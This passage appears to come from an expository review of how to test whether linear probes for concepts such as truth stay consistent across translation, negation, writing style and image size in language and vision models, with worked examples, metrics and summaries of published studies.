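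The right requirement depends on what the tester wants to claim. Someone who plans to monitor a model with one fixed probe needs the same readout and can ignore a low cosine similarity. To claim that English and French share one representation of truth, a tester needs to show at least the same direction, and preferably the same arrangement. Only interchangeable effect is evidence about whether the model uses the representation in the same way.

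### When the readout should change

An unchanged readout is sometimes an error. For example, negating a statement should reverse a readout of its truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements without "not" and applied them to negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was close to 0, as it would be for a probe that ignored "not". The problem disappeared by the middle layers. A tester who expected negation to leave the readout unchanged would have passed the early layers and failed the later ones.

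A premise in the prompt can also change what is true in context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how a truth readout should respond to such a premise. One of its examples is the statement "The children are wet", about a picture the model can't see.

| Text before the statement | How the readout should move |
|---|---|
| "Four children are playing in some water" is correct | Up, or not at all |
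| A premise that contradicts the statement | Down, or not at all |
| An unrelated premise | Not at all |
| Random characters | Not at all |
| "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect | Depends on whether the model should accept what the prompt asserts |

If the model goes by what the prompt asserts, the last premise shouldn't raise the readout. If it goes by its own estimate of whether the children are in the water, the words "correct" and "incorrect" should make no difference. The researchers score the model against both predictions, since a model that responds to the premise can't fully satisfy both.

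The probes' readouts often changed when they should have stayed the same. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with probes trained on statements without premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise often shifted the readout about as much as the real premise did. When the training data included premises, the unwanted shift fell to between 0.4 and 0.8 times the shift from the real premise, so at least part of the problem came from how the researchers had trained the probes.

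For the Paris statement, a tester has to choose whether the probe should track truth in the world or truth in the context. After "In this novel, Paris is a city in Germany", the statement "Paris is in France" is false in the novel but true in the world. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This change is a failure if the probe is meant to track truth in the world, but it may be correct if the probe is meant to track what holds in the conversation, as it may be in the pirate example.

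Translation can change meaning less obviously. Dumas and colleagues accept "commerce", "magasin" or "boutique" as the French for "shop". They also accept "Katze" or "Kater" as the German for "cat", but "Kater" refers to a male cat. A probe for "animal" should give the same readout for "cat" and "Kater", while a probe for "male" should give different readouts. Whether a transformation belongs in T therefore depends on the concept, and a tester should decide what result to expect for each pair before running the probe.

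### Unit tests for concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1998 that concepts must apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and act as causes of thought. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turns parts of this theory into four tests, modelled on the small automatic checks programmers write for their code.

The experiments tested five networks that classify images, three of them already trained on other images, and used linear probes to read their features. Each of the 18 classes had an invented name, such as "dax", and combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy outline.

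| Test | What the system must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| is_grounded | Name the right class when only one visual feature changes | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| is_token_of_type | Recognise "vertical" in classes that the probe has not seen | Passed, with about 75% accuracy or more |
| is_modular | Lose the layout when the tester erases it, but keep shape and outline | Largely passed |
| is_causal | Stop distinguishing classes that differ only in the erased feature | All five networks failed |

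Passing is_grounded depended on the training data. Accuracy fell when colour nearly always matched the class in training but the test images broke that link. Even with a 99% match in training, the three pretrained networks still got about 75% right, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

is_token_of_type is a "same readout" test in which the transformation changes the other features of the image. The 75% figure comes from probes that saw each feature in only one class, and probes trained on most of the classes did much better. A tester who trained only the narrow probes might have blamed the network for some of the errors that came from the probes' limited training data.

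The is_modular test also requires that a concept can be erased from the activation without damaging other information, which none of the four requirements includes. For example, a truth probe could give the same readout in English and French even if erasing truth from the activation always damaged the information about Paris.

After Lovering and Pavlick erased the layout, probes could no longer find it, but the classifier still distinguished classes by layout far better than chance. This failure on is_causal has two possible explanations. The classifier may have relied on a part of the activation that the probes didn't use, or the erasing method may have been too weak, since the reported results come from removing only the most prominent direction for each feature. Removing more directions damaged all the features, which also counts as a failure.

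Lovering and Pavlick also checked whether the networks build each class out of its features over successive layers. At each layer, accuracy on whole classes was close to the accuracy expected from combining the feature probes. But on individual images, the class predictions and the combined probes mostly disagreed until the final layer. They call this inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing would disagree in the same way.

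## Running an internal test step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model represents truth in the same way in English and in French. The test takes seven steps:

1. Choose the concept (truth) and the transformation (translation), and decide what should happen. Here, each statement should get the same label in both languages.
2. Write matched pairs, with every statement in both languages, and a hard negative for each statement.
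3. Divide the items into a training set and a test set, with no city in both.
4. Choose the layer and the token position to read.
5. Train a probe on the English training statements only.
6. Apply the probe to the English and French test statements without changing its weights or threshold.
7. Compare the two readouts for each statement.

For Paris, the second step gives four inputs:

| | English | French |
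|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Paris is in France | La ville de Paris se trouve en France |
| False | The city of Paris is in Japan | La ville de Paris se trouve au Japon |

The labels should agree across each row and differ down each column. A probe that labels everything true would fail the column check. Each country should also appear in both true and false statements. If Japan appeared only in false ones, the probe could learn to label any statement that mentions Japan false, so the data should include true statements that mention Japan, such as ones about Osaka or Kyoto.

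*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) followed these steps with medical facts, using writing style as the transformation. It also repeated parts of the test with different choices, which shows how much each choice can affect the result.

### Building the pairs

The test used 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset modelled on the US medical licensing exam, each paired once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote these 1,000 pairs in four styles, which made 4,000 texts. For example, one question was "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" in the textbook style, "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the style of a clinical note, and "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" as an internet comment. The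 fourth style imitated a patient.

Claude tended to correct the wrong answers while rewriting them, until the researchers added an example of a wrong answer that stayed wrong. Two other models then checked the rewritten wrong answers. In the test set, GPT-5 Nano rejected 40% of them, while Grok 4.3 rejected one out of 300. Whichever model's rejections the researchers removed, the main result changed by less than 0.001 AUROC.

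Length is a more serious problem, because Claude tended to make the correct answers longer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach without the model's activations. Here, word count alone sets a high floor, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten texts, while the probe averaged between 0.63 and 0.78, depending on the style.

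Mishra and colleagues therefore trained and tested a probe on the original exam answers, where word count scores only 0.52. The probe still averaged 0.65, so it detects something besides length, but length may well have raised the main figures. A transfer test can easily hide this kind of artefact. If correct answers are longer in every style, a probe that detects only length will work in every style, and the tester may mistake that for a stable representation of truth.

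### Splitting the data

The probe was trained on 400 facts written in textbook style. It was tested on the other 100 facts, using 200 texts in each style, one correct and one wrong per fact. All versions of a fact have to be in the same set, either training or test, because a probe trained on a fact in one style may recognise it in another.

In an earlier version of their analysis, the researchers tested the other three styles on all 500 facts, including the 400 they had used in textbook style to train the probe. The average drop in AUROC from textbook style to the other styles was 0.053 on all 500 facts and 0.095 on the held-out facts alone, so including the training facts had made the model look more consistent than it was.

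### Choosing the layer and position

If the tester reads the activations at the last token of each text, that token may be a full stop in one version and "lol" in another, and the activations will differ partly for that reason. Mishra and colleagues avoided this by ending every text with the same question, which asked whether the answer was medically correct, and reading the activations at the question's last token. But an activation just before "Yes" or "No" may largely reflect the answer the model is about to give, which would make the internal test closer to an output test.

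Averaging over all the tokens instead of using only the last one can dilute the concept. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones in two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. With a difference-of-means probe, the last token and the average did about equally well in early layers (an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65). In deeper layers, the last token reached about 0.8 and the average generally did worse.

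The choice of layer had a large effect on the medical results. Mishra and colleagues compared three rules:

| How they chose the layer | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each style separately | 0.095 |
| One layer per model, best on average over the four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, chosen on textbook style alone | 0.160 |

They report the first as their main result. But the first two rules use the other styles to choose the layer, which a tester can't do when measuring how well a probe transfers to an unseen style. For that purpose, 0.160 is the better estimate.

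Choosing the best of many layers on the test data also inflates the score. The researchers trained probes on shuffled labels, a simpler test similar to the control tasks that testers use to check how much a probe can learn on its own. Averaged over all layers, these probes had an AUROC of 0.488, about chance level. When the researchers picked the best layer for each model and style, the average rose to about 0.56. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set avoids this inflation.

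### Training the probe, then leaving it alone

A probe's failure on another version of a concept is informative only if the probe works on the version it was trained on. Across the 17 languages in Rahbar's study of grammar probes, transfer accuracy correlated at −0.66 with the distance between languages. But for four of the languages, the probe did no better than chance even on the language it was trained on. Without those four, the correlation was −0.47, and distance explained about half as much of the variation in accuracy.

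In the sixth step, "unchanged" has to cover the preprocessing as well as the weights. Testers often standardise activations by subtracting each number's average and dividing by its spread. Using English averages for the English statements and French averages for the French ones removes the overall shift between the languages before the test begins. This is a legitimate way to test whether the two languages share the same arrangement, but it can hide a change that would mislead a fixed probe in use.

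### Four scores

For statement i, let hᵢ be the English activation and h′ᵢ the French one. The English probe, with weights w and constant b, gives them the scores

sᵢ = w·hᵢ + b and s′ᵢ = w·h′ᵢ + b.

Let yᵢ and y′ᵢ be the labels that the probe assigns to the two versions, and let w′ be the weights of a second probe, trained separately on French. A square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 when it doesn't. With n statements, of which n₁ are true and n₀ are false, the four scores are:

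- transfer AUROC = (1 / n₁n₀) Σ [s′ᵢ > s′ⱼ], summed over every true statement i and false statement j (a tie counts as a half)
- flip rate = (1 / n) Σ [yᵢ ≠ y′ᵢ]
- mean change in readout = (1 / n) Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)
- cosine = w·w′ / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖), where ‖w‖ is the length of w

| Score | Requirement it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer AUROC | Same readout, but only the order of the scores | A drop or rise in all the scores; changes in order among the true statements or among the false ones |
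| Flip rate | Same readout, as a label | Changes that don't cross the threshold; errors that are the same in both versions |
| Mean change | Same readout, on average | Changes in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Cosine | Same direction | Shifts that move scores across the threshold; whether the differences between the directions affect any readout |

These four do not test for the same arrangement or for interchangeable effects. For the arrangement, *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi and Li, 2026) proposes latent state stability and knowledge topology stability, which compare activations after removing the shared shift. Testing for interchangeable effects requires activation patching.

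The constant b cancels out of the mean change, leaving w·(average h′ − average h), the part of the shared shift that lies along the probe's direction. Subtracting this mean from each statement's own change leaves the item-specific drift along that direction. Calculating the mean change separately for true and false statements can reveal changes that cancel out in the overall mean. If the scores of true statements fall by 1 and those of an equal number of false statements rise by 1, the overall mean change is zero, although the two groups have moved 2 units closer together. The units are arbitrary, so the tester needs to compare a change with the usual gap between true and false scores to judge its size.

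Transfer AUROC and cosine can give quite different impressions. Yao and colleagues trained one set of probes on questions from Twitter and another on questions from Reddit. When they applied each set to the other site's questions, the AUROC was around 0.7 to 0.8, but the cosine between the Twitter and Reddit probe directions was typically only 0.2 to 0.4.

The two sets of probes also ranked different questions highest. The researchers ranked the same questions with both sets and compared the top fifth of each ranking. Often, less than 20% of the questions that appeared in either top fifth appeared in both, compared with about 11% expected for two random fifths. In one model, the Reddit direction gave its highest scores to questions that structure a long argument, while the Twitter direction gave its highest scores to short outbursts such as "Wait, what?" A high transfer AUROC is therefore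 weak evidence that the model has a single representation of the concept. However, the experiment had no matched pairs, so the two sites differ in much more than one transformation.

Cosine similarity and transfer sometimes agree. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares probes from different layers of one model. Probes from later layers point in similar directions and can replace one another, while early and late probes are nearly orthogonal and transfer poorly.

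A fall in transfer AUROC may also mean that the changed inputs contain less information. Garg shows this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data became noisier, the share of variation that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the maximum share predictable from the inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between the floor and this ceiling before the change and 82% after it. A good translation should lose very little information, but terse clinical shorthand might lose some.

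### An example with 200 statements

Suppose the test set has 100 true and 100 false statements, each in English and French. The English probe labels 190 of the 200 statements correctly in each language, an accuracy of 95%. The number of statements whose label flips between languages depends on whether the probe mislabels the same statements in both.

Let c be the number of statements that the probe gets wrong in both languages. It then gets 10 − c wrong only in English and 10 − c wrong only in French, and these are the statements that flip:

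flips = 2 × (10 − c).

| Wrong in both languages | Wrong only in English | Wrong only in French | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10% |

If errors in the two languages were unrelated, we would expect about 19 flips (200 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05), close to the maximum. The tester can therefore learn very little about consistency from equal accuracies.

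*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) proves a general form of this limit for multiple-choice questions asked with the options in different orders. If the model's answer to a question changes between versions, it must be wrong in at least one of them, so with K versions and an average accuracy A, the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A). Here that limit is 2 × 0.05, or 10%. The paper also shows that the accuracies of any two versions can differ by at most the flip rate.

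Engineers who compress models face the same problem when they check whether the smaller model still gives the same answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts answers that change between correct and incorrect, while Ok and colleagues count any change of answer. For a probe with two labels, the two counts are the same because both versions of a statement have the same correct label.

A tester should report how far each flipped score moved, because some flips are more serious than others. In the multiple-choice tests, flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. The equivalent for a probe is a score near the threshold. A change from 0.1 to −0.1 may be little more than noise, but a change from 3 to −3 needs an explanation.

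### How certain is the flip rate?

Twenty flips in 200 statements give a flip rate of 10%, but another 200 statements would probably give a different figure. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tests compressed models, reports flip rates with a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that works even when the count is small. For 20 flips in 200 statements, the 95% interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. For no flips in 200, it runs from 0% to 1.9%, so the true flip rate could still be 1%.

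That work also reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders to measure how many answers flip through noise alone. A tester can do the same with a probe.

The Wilson interval treats the 200 statements as independent, although the true and false statements about Paris share a city. Mishra and colleagues handle this with a bootstrap. They draw facts at random, with replacement, keeping the correct and wrong versions of each together, and recalculate the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results gives the interval. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.80 in textbook style (0.74 to 0.86) and 0.68 on clinical notes (0.62 to 0.74). A tester can usually get a narrower interval for the difference between the two styles by calculating that difference in each repetition, because a fact that is hard in one style is often hard in the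 other.

McNemar's test misses flips that cancel out, but it can show whether they go mostly in one direction. If the probe gets e statements right only in English and f only in French, the statistic is

(e − f)² / (e + f).

This is 0 if the 20 flips are split equally, so a tester claiming consistency should also report the flip rate and its interval.

### A uniform drop in scores

Now suppose that every French score is exactly 1 lower than the English score for the same statement. The probe still gets 190 right in English. There, 30 of the true statements it labels correctly score between 0 and 1, as do 2 of the 5 false statements it labels true. In French, all 32 score below 0.

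| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| True statements labelled true | 95 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| False statements labelled false | 95 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 81% |

The flip rate is 16%. McNemar's statistic is (30 − 2)² / 32 = 24.5. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring.

The AUROC doesn't change, because subtracting 1 from every score keeps them in the same order. If the drop comes from a shared shift alone, a difference-of-means probe trained on French will also have a cosine of 1 with the English one. Two of the four measures, AUROC and cosine, would then suggest perfect consistency. The mean change of −1 explains the flips, and moving the French threshold to −1 would undo all of them.

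Real shifts are less tidy, but the best cutoff does change with style. For the Llama model, Mishra and colleagues found the cutoff on the probe's output, which runs from 0 to 1, that best separated correct from wrong answers. It was 0.64 for textbook style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for internet comments. The probe labelled 63% of the internet comments correctly with the usual cutoff of 0.5, and 68% with the best one. The 68% is optimistic because the researchers chose the cutoff using the test texts. The AUROC also fell when the style changed, so a shared shift can't be the whole explanation.

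A shifted threshold is acceptable when a probe only ranks statements for human review, but not when the probe triggers an automatic alarm at a fixed score.

### Training on all versions together

Training the probe on English and French together tests only whether some direction separates true from false in both languages. A model can pass this test even if it represents truth in two unrelated ways, one for each language.

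Suppose English truth appears only in the first number of an activation and French truth only in the second:

| | Activation | Score with w = (1, 0), trained on English | Score with w = (1, 1), trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, true | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| English, false | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| French, true | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| French, false | (0, −2) | 0 | −2 |

The probe trained on both languages has perfect accuracy and no flips. The English probe gives every French statement a score of zero, because nothing it learned from English applies to French.

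Anyone who needs a monitor that works in several languages should probably still train it on all of them. The combined probe can also help explain a failed transfer test. When Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on an equal mixture of the four styles, the AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and fell by no more than about 0.03 on textbook style. Narrow training data had therefore caused part of the original drop. But the improvement doesn't show that the model uses one direction for all four styles.

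### A complete case: body size in images

Tests of internal invariance began in computer vision. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, measured it in single units, each of which produces one number. They set a threshold for each unit so that it would "fire" on about 1% of random images. They then found the images that activated the unit most strongly, transformed them slightly, and counted how often the unit still fired. The invariance score is

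S = firing rate on the transformed images / firing rate on random images.

A unit that fires on 20% of the transformed images scores 0.20 / 0.01 = 20. Dividing by the unit's overall firing rate serves the same purpose as hard negatives, because a unit that fires on everything scores only 1. For many of the transformations, the researchers used video and treated the frames shortly before and after an image as its transformed versions. In a network designed to tolerate small movements, the score for objects turning in three dimensions rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. In an ordinary stack of layers, scores rose only modestly with depth.

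This method needs no labels, but it can't test a concept that is spread over many units. Schwalbe (2021) tested such concepts with linear probes in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*. Her application was automated driving, where a network that represents pedestrians well only at one distance could be dangerous. She tested the concepts leg, arm, foot, hand and eye in AlexNet and VGG16, which classify photographs, and in Mask R-CNN, which finds and outlines the objects in them.

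A vision network of this type has an activation vector for each region of the image. Schwalbe's probe applies the same weights to every region and produces a map of where, say, the legs are. She scored each map by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shared with the correct map divided by the total area the two covered.

The photographs didn't record how far away people were. Schwalbe therefore estimated each person's height in the image from the distances between marked points such as the wrists, using standard body proportions. She used three size groups:

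| Group | Estimated body height relative to the image |
|---|---|
| Far | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Close | 0.71 to 1.33 (part of the body may be outside the picture) |

Every body part had more than 10,000 training examples in each size group and at least 300 test examples. For each part, she trained one probe on people of all sizes and, for comparison, others on one size group each.

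The all-size probes did somewhat better on some size groups than on others, but the differences were no larger than Schwalbe expected from the way IoU treats small objects. The single-size probes had no clear advantage on their own group and sometimes did worse than the all-size probe. In the best-performing layers, each single-size direction had a cosine above 0.7 with the all-size direction, and the direction for the "far" group deviated most. She concluded that the networks' representations of body parts are mostly invariant to size.

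The single-size probes give the best evidence that the networks don't represent near and distant legs separately. If they did, a probe trained only on distant legs should have found those legs better than a probe trained on all sizes, but it didn't. The all-size probes had more training data, though, which may have hidden some of the advantage of training on one size.

The cosines are weaker evidence than they seem. In the two-language example above, the combined direction (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles to each other. The "far" and "close" directions could likewise have almost nothing in common, even though each has a cosine of just over 0.7 with the all-size direction. Comparing them with each other, or applying the "close" probe to distant people, would have shown whether they are similar.

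The images weren't matched pairs either. The distant people were different people in different scenes, so other things varied along with size. Resizing the same photographs would have isolated the effect of size. IoU also penalises errors on small objects more heavily, so a real weakness on distant people would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the measure.

A network may also divide a concept such as "car" into "proximate car" and "distant car", and a single direction trained on all the examples can average out the difference (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*). Even 50 to 100 training images can be enough for smaller sub-concepts to disappear. Mikriukov and colleagues instead fit a separate direction to each image and look for clusters among the directions. In several vision networks, they found that concepts do split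 into sub-concepts and that different concepts, such as "bus" and "truck", overlap.

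## Rewording, negation and changes of task

Researchers have tested truth with probes more often than any other concept, and their conclusions conflict. Some report a single truth direction that works on almost any statement, while others report that inserting the word "not" is enough to make a truth probe fail.

Marks and Tegmark argued early on for a general truth direction. They trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and similar statements with "smaller", then applied them to claims about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the probes were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish claims, although the two sets share no topic.

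The probes might instead have detected how likely the text was. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish set, so results on that set can't show which of the two the probes detected. Negated statements are more useful for this because their likely completions can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text, it did worse than chance at distinguishing true from false statements on some sets where true statements tend to be improbable.

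### The failure on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier truth probe (a small neural network) for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on ordinary statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and tested it on a held-out topic, scientific facts. Its accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, but fell to between 37% and 41% on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

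The probe did worse than guessing on the negated statements, about half of which were true. It tended to label the true ones false and the false ones true. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised its accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". On a dataset of well-known facts stated without negation, a probe for any of these would look like a probe for truth.

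### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions. They model the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement (one without "not") and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while t_P separates them in opposite directions depending on whether the statement contains "not".

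For statements about cities, τ × p is +1 when the city is in the country and −1 when it isn't, whether or not the sentence is negated. So t_P may just represent whether "Paris" and "France" match. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a similar feature for the "close association" of two words.

In the example below, each activation has two numbers. The first shows truth and the second shows whether the city and country match. The three columns represent an early, a middle and a late layer. Truth becomes stronger relative to match from the early layer to the late one.

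| Statement | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −2) | (−2, −1) |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | (2, −2) | (2, −1) |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 1) |

Now train a difference-of-means probe at each layer on the two affirmative statements only, with a threshold of zero. Its weights are (2, 4) at the early layer, (4, 4) at the middle one and (4, 2) at the late one. It gives these scores:

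| Statement | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −10 | −16 | −10 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | 6 | 0 | −6 |

The probe is perfect on affirmative statements at every layer. On negated ones, it is always wrong at the early layer, uninformative at the middle layer and always right at the late layer.

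A second probe, trained only on the negated statements, would have cosines of −0.6, 0 and 0.6 with the original. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in the 13-billion-parameter Llama model. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they aligned.

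Training on all four statements solves the problem, because the match feature then averages out and the weights become (2, 0) at the early layer. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, accuracy rose mainly on negated statements about Spanish words. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger and colleagues' model to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and the general direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements.

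This may also explain why extra training data helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 others, so only about 3% of the training data contained "not". In the example, a mixture like that would barely change the probe's weights. But their probe was nonlinear and could in principle have learned a separate rule for negated statements, so the small proportion may not be the whole explanation.

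### Models of different ability

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the problem was in the language model rather than the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested the probes on negated versions of the statements. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

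| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, trained to follow instructions | 6 of 6 |

In all but the weakest models, the four types of probe performed about equally well. Bao and colleagues therefore concluded that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that a simple probe can find it when it exists.

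An AUROC just above 0.5 is a low bar, though, and they read only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, only the Spanish vocabulary showed a clear peak in this separation. A truth direction that this model forms in a later layer would not have appeared in the test.

The same probes did better on other changes. For these tests, Bao and colleagues trained them on both affirmative and negated statements, using the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The probes worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three topics. They also worked on question-answer pairs from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where they had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself.

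When the prompt began with five solved examples, the probes performed nearly the same on MMLU whether all five were correct or three were wrong. This is good evidence that the probes detect the truth of the last answer rather than the general reliability of the text.

Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's own answers to trivia questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe kept. From these figures, the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. It had learned something that applies to trivia, but it was a weak filter.

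### From one fact to counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues tested whether truth directions persist when a statement takes more steps to check. They used three sets of statements from Marks and Tegmark (F0 to F2 below) and created six more. Each set had 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. They trained a probe on each set at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | What it takes to check | Example |
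|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France" |
| F1 | One fact and "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" |
| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Counting among 2 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Counting among 5 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
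| F5 | Two counts among 6 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, and so on |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

On F0 to F3, probes were almost perfect on their own task from early or middle layers. On F4, F5 and the arithmetic, they could read truth only in later layers, and often less clearly. A model can check F3 by looking up two separate facts, even though it looks like counting. That shortcut no longer works with three cities, and the probe's AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Using five cities made little further difference.

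A probe trained on F0 worked well on F1 and F2 in later layers but poorly on F4 and F5. A probe trained on F4 itself reached 0.82, so the model did contain some information about the right count. A probe trained on F3 missed most of that information, reaching only 0.57 on the same statements. An inability to count reliably would therefore not fully explain the poor result on F4.

Arithmetic gave both the best and some of the worst transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2, so it could classify "Paris is in France" as true. Yet it did much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still on those with three. The number of steps limited transfer more than the change of topic did. However, the harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer them correctly.

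### How one layer can support opposite conclusions

The results for negation depend heavily on the layer. The F0 probe is nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4, but it gets negated statements backwards in layers 4 to 10 (an AUROC near 0) and classifies them correctly by the middle layers.

To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation associated with truth lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, about 0.38 lay along t_P and 0.10 along t_G. At layer 12, each had about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's share was shrinking. The two-number example follows the same sequence, with the probe starting to handle negation once truth is stronger than match.

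Every statement in F1 contains "not", so a probe that detected only "not" would give them all about the same score, for an AUROC near 0.5. To get nearly all of them backwards, a probe has to detect something like the match between city and country. So Poulis and colleagues, who call t_P the polarity direction, can't be quite right to infer that early probes mostly capture whether a sentence is negated.

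Three testers who each read a single layer of this model could reach three different conclusions:

| Layer | How a probe trained on affirmative statements does on negated ones | Conclusion the tester might draw |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Reverses nearly all of them | The model has no consistent representation of truth |
| 12 | Succeeds on four of six topics, in Bao and colleagues' test | Truth needs two directions, or depends on the topic |
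| 25 | Works well | The model has one truth direction |

Bürger and colleagues also analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-direction result describes the model partway through its computation. If the two directions are about equally strong at that layer, small differences between topics could determine whether the probe succeeds, which would explain Bao and colleagues' mixed results for this model.

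The importance of the layer also weakens the link Bao and colleagues drew between ability and consistency. Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer among F0, F1 and F2 in all four of their models, including a Gemma 2 model with only two billion parameters, so a model doesn't need 70 billion parameters to represent the truth of simple negated facts consistently. Ability may still matter, because that Gemma model is newer than Llama 2 and they tested only statements about cities.

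The choice of layer can't explain everything. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, where, judging by the later results, we would expect success. Their model was older, their scientific facts were more varied than statements about cities, and their training data contained little negation. We don't know which of these differences mattered most.

### Asking the model to judge

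In most of these experiments, the model only read a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. As the earlier comparison showed, the truth direction for simple facts with this added text was nearly perpendicular to the direction without it.

Including the question also improved some transfers. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to F0–F2 without the question, but its average AUROC was 0.96 with it. The exact wording mattered little, since probes trained with different wordings pointed in similar directions. The question may cause the model to put its verdict in the same place whether it has checked a sum or a fact. No instruction made simple probes work on the harder counting tasks.

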